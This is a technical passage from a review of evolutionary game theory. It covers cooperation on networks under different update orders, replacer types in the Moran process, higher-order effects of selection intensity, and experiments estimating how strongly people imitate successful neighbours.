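Now place the individuals at the points of a network. Each has k neighbours, plays the game only with them and adds up the k payoffs. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, compared two orders of events for the donation game:

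- Death–birth: a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the place in proportion to fitness. Under weak selection, and with N much larger than k, selection favours cooperators if g/h > k.
- Birth–death: an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Selection never favours cooperators, whatever the benefit.

The two orders differ only by the factor (N − 2)/(N − 1) without a network, but on a network they lead to opposite results whenever g is more than k times h.

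Offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators tend to have cooperating neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues estimate the size of this effect with a pair approximation, which describes the population by the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. Let q_CC be the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator is a cooperator, and q_CD the chance that a given neighbour of a defector is one. Under weak selection the local clustering settles quickly, while the overall share of cooperators changes slowly, and it settles where

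(k − 1)(q_CC − q_CD) = 1.

Among k − 1 of its k neighbours, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator than a defector has.

Under death–birth, a cooperator and a defector next to the same empty place compete for it. Whoever lived there affected both payoffs equally, so only the other k − 1 neighbours matter for the benefits. The cooperator receives one additional gift, worth g, and pays h to each of its k neighbours. Its payoff minus the defector's is therefore

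g − kh,

which is positive if g/h > k.

Under birth–death, the type of a place can change only where a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, and these two compete to reproduce. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour and receives its gift. The two gifts cancel, which leaves

−kh.

With four neighbours, g = 5 and h = 1, a cooperator is ahead by 1 under death–birth and behind by 4 under birth–death. The results differ because a cooperator under birth–death helps the individual it competes with, while under death–birth the competitors for a place may not be neighbours of each other, so its help can go to individuals it is not competing with.

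Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the death–birth rule with a million simulated invasions per setting on cycles, lattices, random networks and scale-free networks, in which a few individuals have very many links. They used w = 0.01, populations of 100 and 500, and an average of 2 to 10 neighbours. The condition g/h > k was necessary but not quite sufficient, and the simulations matched it more closely in the larger populations. Under imitation updating, the individual chosen to update may also keep its own type. This raises the threshold to k + 2, because a defector next to a cooperator earns more and gives up its type less readily.

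Zukewich and colleagues mixed the two orders, since natural populations follow neither strictly. Each step is death–birth with probability δ and birth–death otherwise. For the donation game their condition becomes

g/h > k/δ.

They conclude that only pure birth–death rules out cooperation however large the benefit. Any positive share δ of death–birth steps allows cooperation if the benefit is large enough, but the required benefit rises gradually as δ falls. If one step in ten is death–birth and everyone has four neighbours, the benefit must exceed 40 times the cost.

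Birth–death networks do affect other games. Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the condition for a general game under this rule as

(k + 1)a + (2k − 1)b > (k + 1)c + (2k − 1)d.

If each type does better when common, this means that the barrier x* must be below (k + 1)/(3k). This limit is 5/12 with four neighbours and approaches one third as the number of neighbours k grows. Tit-for-tat over three rounds has a barrier of exactly one third. Weak selection narrowly fails to favour it in any well-mixed population, but does favour it on a large birth–death network.

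*Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) showed that the result against unconditional cooperators holds for every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors on regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* (McAvoy, Rao and Hauert, 2021) described the question as unresolved for networks of arbitrary shape, although most researchers expected the same answer.

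On irregular networks the death–birth threshold is roughly the average number of neighbours, but it also depends on how often each individual updates. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* finds that the threshold is lower when well-connected individuals update less often than their neighbours and higher when they update more often.

On networks, the order of birth and death matters even when the mutant's advantage is constant. Antal, Redner and Sood (2006) found that a fitter mutant with k neighbours has a fixation probability proportional to k when death comes first and to 1/k when birth comes first. With death first, a well-connected individual dies no more often than anyone else and can compete for many vacancies. With birth first, it reproduces no more often than equally fit individuals, and many neighbours' offspring can replace it.

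Hindersin and Traulsen generated random networks of up to 14 individuals and calculated the fixation probabilities numerically. Under birth–death, almost all irregular networks raised the chances of advantageous mutants and lowered those of disadvantageous ones. Under death–birth, almost all did the reverse, and none had the effect typical under birth–death. A cycle of four individuals under death–birth lowers the chances of both kinds of mutant. A mutant with r = 2 takes over with probability 0.421 on the cycle, compared with 0.429 in a well-mixed death–birth population of four.

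*Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a process mixes birth–death and death–birth steps under constant fitness, the fixation probability can rise, fall, or change direction as the share of death–birth steps grows, depending on the network.

### Types that replace only others

In all these rules, type affects the weights in a draw but not which individuals can be drawn. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, drop this restriction. When one of their "replacers" reproduces, its offspring always replaces an individual of the other type. Pecho et al. give as examples fruit-fly cells that trigger the death of weaker neighbouring cells, and people who focus their efforts on those who disagree with them.

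Let C be a replacer with relative reproductive rate r among ordinary D individuals. An ordinary C parent would replace a D with probability (N − i)/(N − 1). For a replacer this probability is 1, so

γ(i) = (N − i) / [r(N − 1)].

At equal reproductive rates, γ(1) = 1, and a lone replacer has no advantage because everyone else is already of the other type. The advantage grows as replacers become more common, and γ(N − 1) = 1/(N − 1). Pecho and colleagues prove that a single neutral replacer takes over a large population with a probability of about √(2/(πN)), instead of 1/N. A single ordinary individual takes over a population of neutral replacers with a probability of about 2e^{−(N−1)}. For N = 10, the exact probabilities are 0.224 and 0.0002, compared with 0.1 for each of two ordinary types.

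For r > 1, the ability to replace only others stops helping a new mutant in large populations, where its fixation probability is 1 − 1/r with or without it. Most mutants that fail do so while rare, when replacing only others hardly helps. For r < 1, the replacer's fixation probability falls roughly like (re^{1−r})^N as N grows, and its chance of being displaced falls roughly like e^{−rN}. In a large population, the first probability is higher than the second if r > 1/e. When mutation is rare, replacers are therefore more common even if they reproduce at 37% of the others' rate. Rescaling w cannot reproduce this, because the advantage is not small and does not come from payoffs.

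### No decision step

In July 2026, Foster and colleagues examined what the Moran process implies when it describes people who change their behaviour. They note that the process "contains no decision step", so the person who updates must adopt the behaviour of whoever the fitness-weighted draw selects. If people differ in wealth or costs, a behaviour that benefits one person may harm another, who still cannot refuse to copy it.

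A rule is *purely extrinsic* if it meets three conditions. First, the chance that a player switches behaviour depends only on payoffs in the present state. Second, that chance rises with the payoff of at least one player who already uses the new behaviour, never falls with the payoffs of such players, and never rises with the payoffs of everyone else. Third, the rule has no built-in preference for either behaviour. The Moran process has been proved to meet all three conditions, as has the Fermi rule, even though the Fermi rule lets a player decline to copy. It has also been proved that, under every purely extrinsic rule, the long-run probability of cooperation has an upper limit in games where defectors out-earn cooperators, even if the players all differ from one another.

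Foster and colleagues show that two other rules can exceed the limit in a public goods game with unequal contributions. In introspection dynamics, players compare their payoff with what they would earn after switching strategies. In aspiration dynamics, they compare it with a level they hope to reach.

In the donation game, a cooperator that compares its payoff with a defector's sees a gap of −h − g/(N − 1). If it instead compares its payoff with what it would get by defecting, the gap is only −h, the cost of cooperating, since its partners stay the same. With three players, g = 3 and h = 1, the disadvantage of cooperating shrinks from 2.5 to 1. Cooperation is still disadvantageous, but the g/(N − 1) term, which arises because players don't interact with themselves, is gone, and so is the reward for harming others.

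## 2010 to 2021: results beyond weak selection

Under weak selection, replacing one fitness function with another only changes the scale of w. In 2010, Wu and colleagues examined how far this agreement goes by expanding the fixation probability to second order in w. They let fitness be any non-negative, non-decreasing function f(wπ) with f(0) = 1, which includes both 1 + wπ and e^{wπ}.

### The second-order term

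The ratio γ(i) becomes f(wπ_D)/f(wπ_C). Its logarithm is easier to handle, because a product of ratios then turns into a sum. For small w,

ln f(wπ) ≈ f′(0)wπ − ½[f′(0)² − f″(0)]w²π²,

where f′(0) is the slope of f at zero and f″(0) is its second derivative there. Subtracting the expression for C from the one for D gives

ln γ(i) ≈ −f′(0)wΔπ(i) + ½[f′(0)² − f″(0)]w²[π_C(i)² − π_D(i)²].

The first-order term contains only the payoff difference and the slope of f at zero, so a function with slope 2 at intensity w gives the same first-order result as a function with slope 1 at intensity 2w. The one-third law therefore holds for every f with a positive slope at zero.

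The second term depends on the sum of the payoffs as well as their difference, since π_C² − π_D² = Δπ(π_C + π_D). When fitness is 1 + wπ and payoffs are positive, this term counteracts the first, because a fixed payoff difference is a smaller share of a larger fitness.

In the fixation probability, the w² term has two parts:

f′(0)²[S₁²/N³ − S₂/(2N²)] − [f′(0)² − f″(0)]S₃/(2N²).

Here S₁ is the sum of the running totals Δπ(1) + … + Δπ(k) over all k from 1 to N − 1, S₂ is the sum of their squares, and S₃ is the sum of the running totals of π_C² − π_D². The first part again depends only on payoff differences. The second part depends on the payoffs and the curvature of f, so rescaling w cannot remove it.

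Take the donation game with three individuals, g = 3, h = 1 and w = 0.1. The first-order value is 0.250 for both functions below, and the second-order term separates them:

| Fitness | To second order | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| e^{wπ} | 0.253 | 0.254 |
| 1 + wπ | 0.260 | 0.259 |

The exact value for fitness 1 − w + wπ is 0.252, because w = 0.1 means slightly stronger selection in that form.

Copying rules agree with one another to a higher order in w. If an individual copies another with probability g(wΔπ), then γ = g(−wΔπ)/g(wΔπ). Reversing the sign of Δπ turns γ into 1/γ, so ln γ contains only odd powers of w. Two copying rules that agree at first order therefore also agree at second order. Their fixation probabilities first differ at w³, but their fixation times already differ at w².

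### A fitness function that breaks the one-third law

The one-third law requires a nonzero slope at zero. Wu and colleagues' counterexample is f = 1 + (wπ)³, whose first and second derivatives both vanish there. The first effect of the game then appears at order w³, and its sign depends on the cubes of the average payoffs. In a large population, a single C beats a neutral mutant if

a³ + 2a²b + 3ab² + 4b³ > c³ + 2c²d + 3cd² + 4d³.

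Suppose a = 6, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 3. The barrier x* is 2/5, and a + 2b = 8 is less than c + 2d = 9, so the one-third law says that selection opposes C. With cubic fitness, the two sides become 310 for C and 270 for D, so selection favours C, because cubing gives the payoff of 6 more weight. The example is artificial, since it requires small payoffs to have almost no effect on reproduction, but it shows that the law depends on fitness being approximately linear in payoff.

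Huang and colleagues allowed fitness to depend on w and π separately and found that the first-order result requires only that the rate at which fitness changes with w at w = 0 have the form k₀π + c₀. The constant c₀ drops out, and a positive k₀ rescales w. If k₀ is negative, higher payoffs reduce reproduction and the one-third law reverses.

### Why exponential fitness depends only on differences

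With fitness e^{wπ}, the ratio is

γ(i) = e^{wπ_D}/e^{wπ_C} = e^{−wΔπ(i)}

at every intensity. Adding 10 to every payoff multiplies all fitnesses by e^{10w}, which cancels. The process also has exactly the same γ as the Fermi rule, and so the same fixation probabilities, although the two differ in speed. Products of γ become sums in the exponent without any approximation:

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} exp{−w[uk(k + 1)/2 + vk]}).

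In the donation game u = 0, so the game is equivalent to a constant relative fitness r = e^{wv}, and Moran's formula for a constant advantage applies.

Exponential fitness has a biological interpretation. In *Interpretations arising from Wrightian and Malthusian fitness under strong frequency dependent selection*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2013) distinguish Malthusian fitness, an exponential growth rate, from Wrightian fitness, which counts offspring. The number of offspring is an exponential function of payoff if payoffs add to the growth rate, and a linear function if they add directly to the number of offspring. The difference is apparent under strong selection but not under weak selection.

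McAvoy and colleagues proved in 2021 that the exponential is the only function F that meets five conditions:

1. F is never negative.
2. F never decreases as payoff rises.
3. F is continuous.
4. Selection intensity multiplies the payoff, so fitness is F(wπ).
5. Adding the same amount K to the payoffs of all competitors leaves each one's chance of reproducing unchanged.

The proof needs only two competitors with payoffs x and y. The fifth condition then says that

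F(x + K)/F(y + K) = F(x)/F(y).

Setting y = 0 gives F(x + K) = F(x)F(K)/F(0). With G(x) = F(x)/F(0), this becomes G(x + K) = G(x)G(K). A continuous function with this property must have the form G(x) = e^{αx}, and the second condition requires α ≥ 0. The factor F(0) cancels whenever individuals compete, and α can be absorbed into w. If payoffs affect survival instead, the same argument gives e^{−wπ} as the weight for dying.

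The result depends mostly on the fifth condition, which is also the most questionable. It implies that a payoff lead of 1 gives the same advantage when competitors earn 101 and 100 as when they earn 1 and 0. But an extra meal may help a well-fed animal much less than a hungry one. McAvoy and colleagues say that the condition need not hold in every population. Fecundity might be zero below some threshold payoff, or rise linearly or concavely with payoff.

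They defend it by arguing that D is the status quo, including all background traits, and that F measures only how readily C spreads. This is reasonable for background wealth that never changes, but less convincing for payoffs from the game itself. In the donation game everyone earns more as cooperators become more common, and the fifth condition rules out any effect of these higher payoffs on competition. If the condition were instead that multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves competition unchanged, the same kind of argument would give powers of the payoff. The theorem shows what a modeller assumes by choosing exponential fitness, not that organisms reproduce this way.

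### When the ranking of strategies changes

When mutation is rare, the most common strategy is the one that the whole population plays for the largest share of the time. In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu, García and colleagues (2013) asked whether the ranking of strategies found under weak selection still holds as w increases. Antal and colleagues had shown that it does for two-player games with two strategies under any copying rule of the kind above. Wu and colleagues point out that the ranking can change in a Moran process with linear fitness, for example when some payoffs are negative and w approaches its maximum.

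Stronger selection can reverse which strategy is favoured even when all payoffs are positive. Let a = 12, b = 1, c = d = 6 and N = 100, with fitness 1 − w + wπ. The weak-selection condition favours C, since 12 × 98 + 1 × 100 = 1,276 exceeds 6 × 100 + 6 × 98 = 1,188. At w = 0.01, a single C is 1.45 times as likely to take over as a single D. The two are equally likely to take over at a w of about 0.15, and at w = 1 a single C is about 10,000 times less likely to do so than a single D. This happens because ρ_C/ρ_D is the product of the fitness ratios f_C/f_D over all mixed states. D always earns 6, while C's payoff ranges from 1 to almost 12. C has the higher average payoff over these states, but a few very low factors reduce a product much more than a few very low terms reduce a sum.

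With three players per game, even the copying rule can change the ranking. Wu and colleagues give an example with a population of 100 in which the Fermi rule preserves the ranking and a very similar S-shaped rule, based on the error function, reverses it. Under the Fermi rule, ρ_C/ρ_D depends only on the sum of all payoff differences. Under the error-function rule and strong selection, it depends roughly on the squares of the differences, so a few large ones can outweigh many small ones. This can't reverse the ranking in a two-player game, because Δπ is linear in the number of C players. If C is ahead when half the population is C, then in every pair of mirror-image states (i and N − i C players), C's larger lead exceeds any lead D has.

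In two-player games, three strategies are enough for the ranking of strategies to change with selection intensity. Wu and colleagues first illustrate rank changes with a five-player public goods game in a population of 100. Cooperators pay 1 into a pool, which is tripled and shared equally among all five players. Defectors pay nothing. Punishers contribute and also spend 0.3 to fine a defector 1. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors are the most common at moderate intensities, with both exponential and linear fitness.

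They then prove that for any smooth, increasing copying rule, any chosen selection intensity and a large enough population, there is a two-player game with three strategies in which all three are equally common both at w = 0 and in the limit of strong selection, but two of them change rank at the chosen intensity. Checking both extremes therefore cannot rule out rank changes in between.

To see how common such games are, they drew payoffs at random from a uniform or a normal distribution, calculated the abundances under the Fermi rule over a wide range of w, and counted rank changes. At least one change occurred in about a quarter of three-strategy games, more than half of four-strategy games, and almost all eight-strategy games. The choice of distribution made little difference.

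These figures overstate the practical problem somewhat. They include swaps between two uncommon strategies, and the calculations raised w as far as the computer could handle, so some swaps may require very strong selection. Researchers also don't choose their games at random. Still, the result shows that in games with many strategies, a weak-selection ranking can't in general be assumed to hold under stronger selection.

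Wang and Durrett (2018), in a paper also called *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, show that a change can occur while w itself is still tiny. They set w = c/N, where c is a constant, and let N grow. (They give the 2013 frequency of rank changes as about 45%, but Wu and colleagues report about a quarter.) One of their examples is a rock–paper–scissors game in which each strategy earns 0 against itself:

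| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

For small c, the ranking depends on how much each strategy earns from the others minus how much they earn from it. The totals are −2, −1 and 3, so strategy 3 is the most common. For large c, only a mutant with an advantage when rare has a real chance of taking over. Strategy 3 replaces strategy 1 at a rate proportional to 4, strategy 1 replaces strategy 2 at a rate proportional to 1, and strategy 2 replaces strategy 3 at a rate proportional to 2. The population spends time in each state in inverse proportion to the rate of leaving it, which gives shares of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. Strategy 2 is the most common because its only successful invader has a small advantage. It overtakes strategy 3 at c of about 2, or w of about 0.002 in a population of 1,000.

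The ranking of strategies can also change with selection intensity in optional games, where players may cooperate, defect or stay out. *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (2014) reports that cooperators and defectors exchange ranks at a "crossing intensity" when the benefit is 1 and cooperating and taking part each cost 0.1. This happens both in a well-mixed Moran population of 100 and on a ring.

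Some weak-selection conclusions also hold under stronger selection. In a two-strategy game in any population structure, C is more common than the other strategy under weak selection when σa + b > c + σd, where σ depends on the structure, the updating rule and the mutation rate but not on the payoffs. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) tested weak-selection predictions by simulation, starting at w = 0.05. In its examples, every qualitative conclusion still held as w increased, and conclusions that assumed rare mutation were less robust than those that assumed weak selection.

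### Cooperation at intermediate intensities

On a network with birth–death updating, weak selection appears never to favour cooperators in the donation game. McAvoy and colleagues found that stronger selection sometimes does. Their network is a star, in which one individual, the hub, has links to all the others, the leaves, and the leaves have no other links. A cooperator pays h once, however many neighbours it has, and divides a benefit g equally among them. Fitness is exponential. With N = 10, g = 5 and h = 1, their formulas give a single cooperator at a random position these chances of taking over:

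| w | Fixation probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.086 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.017 |

A cooperating hub with one cooperating leaf gives up 1 and receives 5, while each defecting leaf receives only 5/9. The hub then reproduces often, and its offspring always replace leaves, which adds donors. But the population must first reach this state, and selection works against each step towards it. If w is too small, the hub's advantage has little effect. If w is too large, the population almost never reaches this state. Cooperators do best at intermediate w, where they are also more likely than defectors to take over.

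The table also shows that "selection favours cooperation" becomes ambiguous outside weak selection. At w = 0.5 a cooperator does better than a neutral mutant, but it would do even better under slightly weaker selection. Under weak selection, the comparisons with neutrality and with slightly weaker selection always agree.

For N = 2,000, McAvoy and colleagues report a peak of nearly 140 times the neutral value, but this is still only about 0.00007. They assume here that mutants arise at birth, so nearly all of them appear at the hub, where some leaf's offspring soon replaces them. The neutral value is therefore only about 2/N², or one in two million. The effect also depends on how cooperators give. If a cooperator loses h and gives g separately for each neighbour, as in the usual donation game on a network, cooperators on the star never do better than neutral mutants.

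Under stronger selection, games with the same expected payoffs can also give different results. On a ring of ten with death–birth updating, g = 4 and h = 1, a cooperator may split its gift between its two neighbours or give all of it to one of them at random. The expected payoffs are the same, and so are the results under weak selection. As w rises, cooperators who split the gift remain more likely to take over than defectors. If they give it all to one neighbour, defectors become more likely to take over at some intensity, because a defector at the edge of a cluster sometimes receives the whole gift.

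### The case for weak selection, and the replies

The usual defence of weak selection is that reproduction depends on many traits, so one game rarely matters much. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) describes the game as a small perturbation of an averaged trait. McAvoy and colleagues make the same point about organisms and extend it to culture, where a single new behaviour may hardly be noticed among a person's many others. Population geneticists also widely accept that most mutations make little difference to fitness.

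Selection is not always weak, because a trait that normally matters little can matter greatly when the environment changes. McAvoy and colleagues cite the peppered moth in England, whose dark form spread after soot covered the trees on which the light form had been hard to see. They also cite stronger selection for heat tolerance in beech trees and great tits as temperatures rise.

The more general reply is that even if w is small, Nw may not be, and the one-third law needs both to be small. If a game changes fitness by a tenth of a percent in a population of 100,000, w is 0.001 and Nw is 100. The argument from many traits supports a small w, but it supports a small Nw only if the population is also small.

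Weak selection also removes effects that researchers may want to study. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) compares games on lattices and on networks with a few very well-connected individuals, and finds that the network's influence fades as selection weakens. It concludes that outcomes at strong and weak selection are not comparable.

The same review mentions another meaning of weak selection, in which the game strongly affects fitness but the mutant's strategy is very similar to the residents'. If both types cooperate at random and the mutant's probability of cooperating is higher by a small amount δ, the payoff differences between them are of order δ, but a − b − c + d is of order δ². The mutant's advantage therefore hardly depends on how common it is, and barriers like those in the tit-for-tat game usually disappear. The argument that mutants resemble their parents supports this version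 of weak selection but does not by itself justify the one-third law for two very different strategies.

### Selection intensity in people

If people copy one another, an experiment can estimate w directly. For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues recruited 400 first-semester biology students and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each student played a Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours on a virtual grid for 25 rounds, choosing one action for all four games each round. In each game, a cooperator earned €0.30 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector, while a defector earned €0.40 against a cooperator and €0.10 against a defector. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten.

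The 15 groups with fixed neighbours provided 5,760 decisions. At first, about 62% matched the rule of copying the most successful neighbour, and the share that didn't match fell by about 4% per round. Many changes had nothing to do with copying. Cooperators with four cooperating neighbours switched to defection 28% of the time (only 45 cases), and defectors with four defecting neighbours switched to cooperation 25% of the time (1,400 cases). Calculations that assume rare mutation do not apply to such behaviour.

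Traulsen and colleagues then fitted the Fermi function to the chance of switching, using the payoff of the best neighbour who had played the other action, and estimated w = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro. At this value, a player would copy a neighbour who earned €0.40 more with a probability of about 0.62, and one who earned €1.60 more, the largest possible gap, with a probability of about 0.87. When they fitted cooperators and defectors separately and allowed for spontaneous switching, they estimated 0.67 ± 0.28 for cooperators and 0.99 ± 0.23 for defectors.

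Later readers have disagreed about whether this intensity counts as weak. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the experiment reflects some aspects of weak selection, and *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) cites experimental evidence that the intensity in humans "might be low". Traulsen and colleagues themselves considered the value too high for weak-selection results to always apply.

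The estimated selection intensity depends on the unit of payoff, so it has to be converted to the units of the game. The students played the donation game with g = 3, h = 1 and a fixed payment of 1 per game, all in units of ten cents. One unit of average payoff over four games is worth €0.40, so the estimate corresponds to w = 0.48. For a well-mixed group of 16 that follows the Fermi rule, the first-order formula then gives a single cooperator a fixation probability of −0.21, while the exact value is about 0.00008. Even the lowest estimate, 0.67 per euro, makes the first-order result negative. Single decisions were quite random, as those who call selection weak observe, but the effect of selection accumulated over a takeover is far too large for the approximation.

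The estimate also assumes that people copy successful neighbours, and the evidence for this is poor. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues reanalysed both treatments in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) and found no significant difference in selection intensity between fixed and changing neighbours. They also found that the most successful neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying that neighbour. When they shuffled the neighbourhoods at random 10,000 times, the real data showed only slightly more copying than the shuffled data, though the difference was statistically significant.

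Another rule, "moody conditional cooperation", describes the choices without using payoffs. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. For students who had just defected, the chance of cooperating fell as the number of cooperating neighbours rose. No student cooperated in every round, and only 11 of the 400 almost always defected, so few kept to one strategy as individuals in the models do.

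*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* describes a similar game on a 13 × 13 grid, and its results also suggest that players did not copy their best neighbour. In simulations with the same payoffs, that rule led either to no cooperation or to almost complete cooperation, never to the level that the players reached. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, found little to no evidence in earlier work that people copy more successful opponents in such games.

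Some indirect evidence supports intermediate intensities. McAvoy and colleagues cite models of bargaining and anticipation games that reproduce people's behaviour when selection is neither weak nor strong. In those studies, as in the grid experiment, the estimated w is the value that best fits a chosen model to the data, so it can't show that people update their behaviour as the model assumes.
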